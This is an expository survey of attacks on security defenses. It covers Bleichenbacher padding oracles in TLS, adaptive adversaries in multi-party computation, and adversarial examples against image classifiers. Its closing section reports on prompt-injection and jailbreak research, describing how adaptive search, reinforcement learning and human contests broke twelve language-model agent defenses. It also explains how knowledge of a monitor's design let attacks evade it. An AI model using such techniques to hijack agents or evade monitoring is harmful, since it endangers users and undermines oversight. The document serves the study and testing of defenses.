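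Bleichenbacher recommended moving to version 2 of PKCS #1, whose padding (OAEP) was designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. The designers of TLS kept the old format for compatibility and added countermeasures. Under TLS 1.0, published in 1999, a server that received a badly formatted block was to substitute a random secret and continue, so that the connection would fail later in the same way whether or not the format was valid.

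Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) explain in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* that TLS 1.0 didn't say clearly what to do if the block contained the wrong version number, and other researchers turned that gap into a new attack. A server that generated a random secret only for invalid blocks could also take measurably longer to process them. Each new version of TLS came with longer and more complicated instructions, and many programmers got them wrong. When Böck and colleagues scanned the web, almost a third of the 100 most popular domains were vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. Some servers always sent the same error code but still revealed whether a block was valid by resetting the connection, waiting for more data, or sending the error twice. To show that the attack was practical, the researchers signed a message with Facebook's private key.

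Böck and colleagues conclude that the old format should have been abandoned in 1998, and that working around a cryptographic attack is a bad strategy. Their evidence supports this, since each patch removed only the signals that researchers had already found. The format still helped anyone who could tell valid messages from invalid ones.

TLS 1.3 dropped this key exchange method, but a server can still be at risk if it shares a key with an older system. In July 2026, the IETF also deprecated the method for TLS 1.2 in Aviram's *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*.

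The flaw keeps coming back in software that still supports the old format. iTnews Asia's *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack* reports that Hubert Kario of Red Hat revived the attack by measuring how long servers took to reply. Three more cases came to light in the summer of 2026:

- **OpenSSL:** functions for decrypting secure email could reveal whether the format was valid. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-42768* rates the severity as low, because nobody knows of an application that exposes the flaw to remote attackers.
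- **Mbed TLS:** the time spent on handling errors gave away the answer. The developers' notice, *Timing side-channel in RSA PKCS#1 v1.5 decryption* (2026), warns that this kind of decryption is still dangerous after the fix.
- **Python's cryptography library:** different failures produced different errors, according to *CVE-2026-69247*, a notice from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE.

OpenSSL's fix is to have the decryption function return a fake message instead of reporting bad padding. The fake message is always the same for a given ciphertext, so an attacker can't expose it by sending the ciphertext twice.

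Choosing a scheme with a proof of CCA2 security would have avoided much of this, but such a proof covers only the feedback included in the security game. In that game, the attacker receives either a decrypted message or a single error symbol, but not the decryption time. Böck and colleagues point out that even OAEP is not fully resistant to padding attacks.

### Attackers who take over participants

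Attackers can also take over, or corrupt, some of the parties running a protocol. In secure multi-party computation, several parties who don't trust one another compute a joint result, such as the outcome of a vote, without revealing their inputs. A static attacker must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive attacker can choose as it runs, based on what it has seen. A passive attacker only reads what the corrupted parties know, while an active attacker also makes them deviate from the protocol.

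Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996), in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*, illustrate the difference with a hidden committee. A dealer picks 10 of 100 parties at random and splits a secret among them so that recovering it requires all ten shares. For example, nine shares can be random numbers, and the tenth can be the secret minus their sum. The dealer then announces who is on the committee.

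A static attacker who can corrupt ten parties has to guess the committee in advance. There are

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

possible committees, so the guess is right about once in 17 trillion times. An adaptive attacker waits for the announcement, corrupts those ten parties, and gets the secret every time. Both attackers know the design and both corrupt ten parties, so the only difference is when they choose.

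A static attacker has a better chance if it can corrupt more parties. If it can corrupt 50 of the 100, it has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of corrupting all ten committee members. In the general version of the example, the committee grows with the number of parties, and the static attacker's chance shrinks exponentially.

The same problem affects seriously proposed protocols. Asharov, Cohen and Shochat (2022), in *Static vs. Adaptive Security in Perfect MPC*, mention a well-known protocol by Rabin and Ben-Or that is secure against static attackers but not adaptive ones. Other researchers later produced a version that resists both.

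Adaptive security is also harder to prove. An attacker who breaks into a computer halfway through a protocol gets whatever the computer has kept, possibly including every earlier message and random choice. Known methods were enough if honest parties reliably erased their old data, but nobody else can check that they have. Canetti and colleagues solved the problem for parties who keep everything, using a new kind of encryption called "non-committing" encryption. An ordinary ciphertext effectively commits its sender to one message, but someone proving a protocol secure has to imitate honest parties without knowing their inputs. Non-committing encryption lets that person create dummy ciphertexts and later explain them as encryptions of either 0 or 1.

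### A protocol with three parties

The committee example needs many parties. Five years later, in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols*, Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues found an example with only three. A dealer D has two bits, s₁ and s₂. D sends s₁ to receiver R₁ and then s₂ to receiver R₂, and each receiver outputs the bit it got. The attacker may corrupt D, R₁ or both, but not R₂.

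Cryptographers judge a protocol like this by comparing it with an ideal world in which a trusted party collects all the inputs and hands out the results. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker against it, some attacker in the ideal world could achieve the same effect. Here, D would give both bits to the trusted party, which would pass one to each receiver.

The protocol is secure against static attackers. An attacker who controls D from the start can send any bits, but in the ideal world it could also give the trusted party any bits. An attacker who controls only R₁ learns s₁, which R₁ would also learn in the ideal world.

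An adaptive attacker can first corrupt R₁ and read s₁. If s₁ is 0, it does nothing more. If s₁ is 1, it corrupts D before the second message goes out and sends 0 to R₂. When the two bits are equal, R₂ always outputs 0, but the attacker has to corrupt D only if both are 1.

No attacker can achieve this in the ideal world. R₁ gets s₁ only after D has handed over both bits, when the attacker can no longer change s₂. The attacker would have to decide whether to corrupt D without knowing anything about the bits, so it would corrupt D equally often whether both were 0 or both were 1. The protocol fails because it reveals one input while the attacker can still change another.

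### When adaptivity gives no extra power

The 2001 paper also proves that static and adaptive security are equivalent in several settings, including when the attacker is passive and the number of parties is small. Roughly, this is because a static attacker can imitate an adaptive one by guessing in advance which parties it will end up corrupting. With five parties there are only 32 possible sets, so the static attacker's chance of learning a secret is at least 1/32 of the adaptive attacker's. If the static attacker's chance is negligible, the adaptive attacker's must be too. With 100 parties there are far more possible sets, and in the committee example the attackers' chances differ by a factor of exactly the number of possible sets.

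The formal proof must show that an ideal-world attacker, called a simulator, can reproduce everything the adaptive attacker sees. Because the protocol is statically secure, the simulator can generate a realistic view for any fixed set of corrupted parties. It starts with nobody corrupted and adds one party at a time. At each step it generates views for its current set, discards any that wouldn't have led the real attacker to corrupt exactly those parties, and uses the first remaining view to see whom the attacker would corrupt next. Without this filter, the simulator could corrupt a set of parties that the real attacker would never choose. The expected running time is proportional to the number of possible sets, so the simulator is efficient only if the number of parties grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the security parameter.

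A protocol is perfectly secure if even an attacker with unlimited computing power has no chance of learning more than it should. For such protocols, static and adaptive security against a passive attacker are equivalent regardless of the number of parties, because adaptivity can't increase a chance of zero. The committee protocol isn't perfectly secure, because a static attacker has a tiny chance of guessing right, which adaptivity can turn into a certainty.

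Under a stricter definition by Dodis, Micali and Rogaway, which also sets no limit on computing power, active attackers gain nothing from adaptivity. The definition requires a point in the protocol at which every party's input becomes fixed, before the attacker learns any output. The protocol with D and two receivers has no such point, because R₁ gets its output while the attacker can still change s₂.

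Asharov and colleagues found a limit to the result for perfect security. The simulator in the 2001 proof may need far more computing time than the attacker it imitates. If designers combine the protocol with ordinary encryption, a simulator with that much time could break the encryption, and the proof for the combined system would no longer work. Assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Asharov and colleagues constructed a protocol that is perfectly secure against static attackers, with an efficient simulator, but has no efficient simulator for adaptive attackers. The protocol is therefore adaptively secure when attacker and simulator both have unlimited computing power, but not when both must be efficient. The researchers also proved that a classic 1988 protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson does have an efficient simulator for adaptive attackers who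 are passive and corrupt fewer than half the parties.

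## Image-classifier defenses and the attacks built against them

Machine-learning defenses rarely come with proofs like those in cryptography, so their designers usually test them by running attacks against them. Defenses for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, have a long record of such tests. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defenses, mostly with attacks written for each specific defense, and broke or weakened all but two.

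### Finding an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a natural one but is misclassified. Given a natural picture x, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. In a targeted attack, x′ must get a specific wrong label t.

Researchers measure closeness in several ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Digital pictures usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a common L∞ limit, 8/255, lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels.

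Carlini and Wagner search for the x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared L2 distance, or distortion. The second contains a loss, which measures how far the classifier is from giving the label t:

ℓ(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ).

The scores are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the picture shows a 1 and the attacker wants the classifier to label it a 7. If the score for 1 is 12 and the score for 7 is 4, the loss is 8. The loss reaches 0 when the two scores tie, and if κ is 5, it stops falling once the score for 7 is 5 higher than the score for 1. A higher κ produces a more confident mistake but usually requires more distortion.

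The attacker minimizes this sum by gradient descent. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how the sum would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The attacker finds a suitable constant c by trial and error. If c is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the picture changes more than it needs to.

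### Adding the detector to the search

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so researchers turned to detectors, which are meant to recognize and reject these images. The attack above doesn't account for a detector, but an attacker who knows about one can include its output in the search.

Suppose a detector outputs a number D(x) that is positive for pictures it considers adversarial and negative for the rest. Carlini and Wagner combine it with the classifier into a single function that has one extra label, "adversarial". The ordinary labels keep their scores, and the extra label gets the score

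(D(x) + 1) × (highest ordinary score).

If the highest ordinary score is 12 and D(x) is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 18 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 6 and loses. So if the combined function labels a picture as a 7, the classifier also labels it as a 7 and the detector accepts it. The attacker can therefore fool both programs with a single search, by running the same search as before on the combined function.

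Another option is to leave the classifier's loss alone and add a second loss, ℓ₂, that falls to zero once the detector accepts the picture. The attacker then minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)).

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner used such attacks in 2017 to test ten detectors from seven papers. They worked mainly with two standard collections of small pictures: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains color photographs of ten kinds of object. Their three threat models differ in the attacker's design knowledge:

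- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's internal parameters. Researchers often call this a white-box attack.

One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, was a classifier retrained with an extra label for adversarial examples. On MNIST it flagged 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks and gave the correct digit for half of the rest, so fewer than one attack in a hundred worked. Perfect-knowledge attacks worked every time, because an attacker who searches on the retrained classifier can make the target label score higher than the "adversarial" label, just as with any other label. The average distortion rose only from 2.05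 to 2.26, about 10%. If spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, this would mean changing each pixel by 8% of full brightness instead of 7%.

The limited-knowledge attack relies on transfer, which means that a picture that fools one network often fools another that does the same job. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended classifier on each half, and used one as the attacker's practice copy. Pictures that fooled the copy fooled the other classifier 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Without the defense, the same procedure was equally successful at an average distortion of 5.1. The attacker needed more than twice as much distortion without the parameters as with them, but the defense itself added only 4%.

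Transfer also works against current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports altering pictures using basic, decade-old techniques on public image-recognition networks. The altered pictures fooled six commercial AI systems at rates between 22% and 100%.

Against perfect-knowledge attackers, five of the ten detectors added no robustness at all, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

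### Detectors that learned the traces of an attack

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against zero-knowledge attackers. Many designers had tested against quick, crude attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which changes the picture in a single step. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which looked for signs of an attack in the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of crude attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks made with the slower search described above, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

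Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector shows how a trace of one attack can look like a general property of adversarial examples. It used principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns ranked by how much they vary across the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly black, and the standard attack made some of them slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. On MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the higher-ranked patterns.

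The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and flagged pictures whose labels varied between runs. It still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which used the combined function. If they had stopped there, the detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attack, but the problem was their loss function. The detector measured variation using probabilities, which can differ by factors of thousands, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They then drew a set of randomized networks and looked for a picture that all of them would mislabel in the same way, which succeeded 98% of the time. This took nearly twice the distortion on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice, and about five times as much on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible.

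### Defenses that hid the gradient

By 2018, more designers were testing against strong iterative attacks, and many new defenses seemed to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine argued, without proof, that their defenses could withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradients that an attacker cannot usefully follow. The adversarial examples still existed, and the researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other in part.

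The thermometer encoding defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. When each pixel value could change by about 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under the new one.

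Random choices can also hide the gradient. Xie and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame before classifying it. An attacker who calculates the gradient for one size and position may produce a picture that doesn't fool the classifier at another. The designers dismissed an attack covering many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over a sample of sizes and positions at each step. The designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. The new attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

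Like the oblivious adversary in paging, this attacker knew the probabilities of the random choices but not their outcomes. Hiding the outcomes helps a great deal in paging, but it did little here because a single altered picture could fool the classifier at nearly every size and position.

PixelDefend rebuilt each picture pixel by pixel into a more typical one before classifying it. This hid the gradient, because a gradient passed back through so many steps shrinks to almost nothing. Since the rebuilt picture closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues skipped the rebuilding when they calculated the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% PixelDefend's designers reported.

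The designers' own results contained some warning signs. For a version of thermometer encoding with additional training, the attack with full access left accuracy at 80%, but pictures made on a different network and then transferred lowered it to 67%. Full access should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been failing for some reason other than the strength of the defense. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or an attack that fails even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

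### Adaptive tests that fell short

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that few designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented every one with well-known techniques. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Because the defenses were chosen to illustrate different ideas, the results don't give a failure rate for all defenses, but they do show that withstanding an attack the designers call adaptive is, by itself, weak evidence that a defense works.

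One common mistake was to borrow an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting its goal. A detector by Roth and colleagues added random noise to each picture and flagged it if the leading label lost too much of its lead. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Their attack averaged over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did, but it still tried to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, and the detector was picking up this unusual confidence. Attacks that make the smallest possible change have the opposite problem because they leave the picture so close to the border between two labels that noise tips it back. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural picture with a different label and altered the attacked picture until its scores from the classifier nearly matched those of the natural picture. Once they also averaged over the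 noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, though it still flagged some ordinary pictures by mistake.

Other designers tested their defenses with attacks that did too little computation. In a defense by Xiao and colleagues, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the picture make the output jump. The designers intended this to make the gradient useless. They ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% accuracy for a version that was also trained on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture at each of 100 steps. Their attack used two million gradient calculations per picture and cut accuracy to 0.16%.

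Even a careful test can have a flawed loss function. Yin and colleagues built a defense with one detector for each label, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold because the designers seemed to have done everything right. An attacker needs to get past only the detector for the wrong label that the classifier gives. The designers' attack also raised the scores of other detectors, which wasted part of the permitted distortion. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label in turn and kept the best result. Accuracy under attack dropped from 30% to 11%, and in another version of the defense from 55% to 37%.

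One randomized classifier was so unstable that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. Its verdict on the same picture could change from one try to the next, so an attacker could keep sending that picture until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues also state an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Withstanding an existing attack, even one that was adaptive against another defense, is therefore only a basic check. In their view, the real test needs an attack designed by hand for the defense being evaluated.

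### Adversarial training

The two ICLR defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both used adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training process. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Here the loss measures how wrong the network is about the true label y, so the attacker wants to raise it. The version by Madry and colleagues looks for

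the θ that minimizes the average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where δ is any change to the picture within the permitted limit, such as 8/255 per color value. For each batch of training pictures, the computer first runs an iterative attack on the network as it currently stands, to find the δ that does the most damage. It then adjusts the network to label the attacked pictures correctly and moves on to the next batch. Each attack is therefore an adaptive one, built against the latest version of the defense.

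Adversarial training protects a model only as well as the attack used in training allows. The adversarial training added to thermometer encoding used an attack that coped badly with the encoding. The reported accuracy was 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The Xiao defense also did far worse than adversarial training alone. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that networks can overfit to the type of attack used in training. Training only against L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes that are small by some other measure.

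RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress with AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks, and adds the results of stronger attacks where it has them. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
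|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best adversarially trained network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Network with a proof of robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

Unlike the defenses above, Madry and colleagues' network has kept most of its reported robustness through eight years of new attacks. Later networks are more robust, but training them takes a lot of data and computation. The best one trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to real ones from CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000. Each step of the attack used in training takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten attack steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The best network's robust accuracy is 73.71%, which means it still fails under attack on more than a quarter of the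 pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

The second-best entry on the CIFAR-10 list adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading network, which raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. As with older defenses, an adaptive attack erased the gain. It took MeanSparse into account and lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

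Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with undefended ones. Where the two had exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The newest robust network in the comparison dates from 2024. The table shows a gap of only about one point between the best defended network and the undefended one, but the defended network is large and recent and was trained with a great deal of extra data, while the undefended one is much smaller.

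### Certified defenses

A robust accuracy of 73.71% is only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. A certified defense provides a lower limit by proving, for particular pictures, that no change within a given distance can alter the label. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy, which follows Goldreich's advice for cryptography, and sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. For the last network in the table, the proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures and the best attack leaves 32.64% correctly labeled, so the network's robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, the network correctly labels fewer than half of unaltered pictures.

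According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), two kinds of certified defense currently give the best results for L2 distance. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score f(x) and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The network has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two pictures,

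|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖.

An attacker has to move the score to zero to change the label, so no change to the input shorter than |f(x)|/K can succeed. If the score is 0.6 and K is 1, the label is safe from any change shorter than 0.6.

K is hard to calculate exactly for a deep network, but the product of the layers' constants is always an upper limit. This limit can be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024, even if no picture triggers the doubling in all ten. Overestimating K shrinks the certified distance by the same factor. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances, so that the limit stays close to the true value.

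Such networks used to be small and did poorly on large collections of photographs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal during training and built networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, their best network labels 57.0% of pictures correctly and certifies 41.2% at an L2 distance of 36/255. A second network, trained for a distance of 1, labels 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. Undefended classifiers reach 91% accuracy on ImageNet, according to Bunzel.

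Randomized smoothing can certify almost any existing classifier. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the leading label gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

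σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified distance is about 1.16.

The defender must estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Sampling is also slow, because the defender must run the classifier on every noisy copy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

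A certificate covers only the changes that its threat model describes, just as a proof of CCA2 security covers only the feedback in the game. The certified distances are often tiny. An L2 distance of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single color value by 36 levels, but spreading the change evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color picture moves each value by less than a tenth of a level. The attacks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list can move all 3,072 values of a picture by eight levels each, for an L2 distance about twelve times as large as 36/255.

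## Language-model defenses under fixed and adaptive attack

Certified defenses for images assume that the attacker can change a picture only slightly, as judged by some measure of distance. Attackers of language models can usually send any text they like, so designers have relied mostly on defenses without proofs, and many have tested them only against a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

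### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that can use software tools, for instance to send messages or pay bills.

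Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that it is the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user's own request is legitimate. They therefore judge a defense by how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes, with and without an attack, as well as by the attack success rate, which an agent could reduce to zero by doing no work.

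Most of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with a bank account, a messaging service, travel bookings or office files. Each case pairs the user's task with a different one planted by the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack, a message written as if it came from the user, with an instruction to do the planted task first.

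### Twelve defenses and four ways to search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defenses of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** the developer adds text that tells the model what to trust. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that a computer has optimized against known attacks.
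- **Training:** the developer trains the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.
- **Filtering:** a separate program looks for attacks in what the model reads or writes. The four filters were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge:** the defense runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel and MELON work this way.

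In every attack, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, keeps the best, and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient descent works well on images but is unreliable for text. Words cannot be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can, and a minor change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The researchers used gradients only against RPO, where the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

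Their second method, reinforcement learning, trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that score well. The model received the description of each defense from its designers' paper. For each case, it had 32 sessions of five tries and received the target's response after every try.

The third method, called a search attack, uses a language model without further training. The model reads a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then writes new variations. A second model rates each variation from 1 to 10, so that the attacker can tell near misses from hopeless attempts. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

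Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which defense, if any, was in place.

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defenses, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. MetaSecAlign's reported rate on AgentDojo's fixed attack was 2%, and the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case and against RPO in 98%. Data Sentinel failed in every trial, and PIGuard did best among the filters, with an attack success rate of 71%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because the models that usually grade such tests can be manipulated too.

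The failure of the three trained defenses fits the experience with adversarial training for images, which helped only if every training step used new attacks made against the current network. These defenses were trained mostly on attacks prepared in advance.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the fixed attack and the search attack on the same set of about 80 AgentDojo cases. These are their results for seven defenses on two models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

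| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
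| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense would have had a perfect score against it. The search attack succeeded on 75% of the same undefended cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, and Spotlighting barely affected it. The fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, but MetaSecAlign alone had already cut the rate to 5%.

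Some defenses made attacks harder. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. However, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

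### What MELON shows about feedback and design knowledge

Most of these attackers both knew the design and received feedback, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The test of MELON comes closer to separating the two effects.

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's real request and then with a dummy request to summarize whatever the tools returned in the first run. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, MELON raises an alarm, because the second run didn't include the user's request and the instruction must have come from the tool output.

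On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the fixed attack got past MELON in 23% of cases. A search attack with access to the agent's responses but no information about MELON succeeded in 76%. By chance, it found texts that led the agent to act during the real task but not during the summary. When the researchers gave the search MELON's paper and code, it soon identified the principle and produced instructions that applied only if the agent was not summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%.

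Feedback and repeated tries therefore account for 53 of the 72 percentage points between the fixed attack and the strongest one, and knowledge of the design accounts for the other 19. Keeping the design secret would have protected the agent in only about one case in five. The secret would also be hard to replace if it leaked. Rewording the dummy request, as one might change a key, probably wouldn't help, because an attacker needs to know only that the second run asks for a summary. The test doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of search budget, since the attacker who knew nothing about MELON had plenty of both.

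### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

The comparison favors the human attackers, because up to several hundred people tried each combination and the search attack ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search attack beat the other two. One run of the search was therefore about as good as one skilled person, and much of the gap between 69% and 100% may come from having many independent attackers. The researchers expect that running the search several times would raise its success rate considerably, because its results vary a lot between runs.

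An attacker may need only one successful injection, so a low success rate per submission can make a defense look stronger than it is. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of the contest's submissions succeeded on any model, but contestants still produced 69 successful injections.

### Other tests of the same kind

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight defenses they tested, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). Several groups published similar comparisons in 2026. Most found the same pattern, but adaptation explains less of some of their headline numbers than it seems to.

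He and colleagues tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

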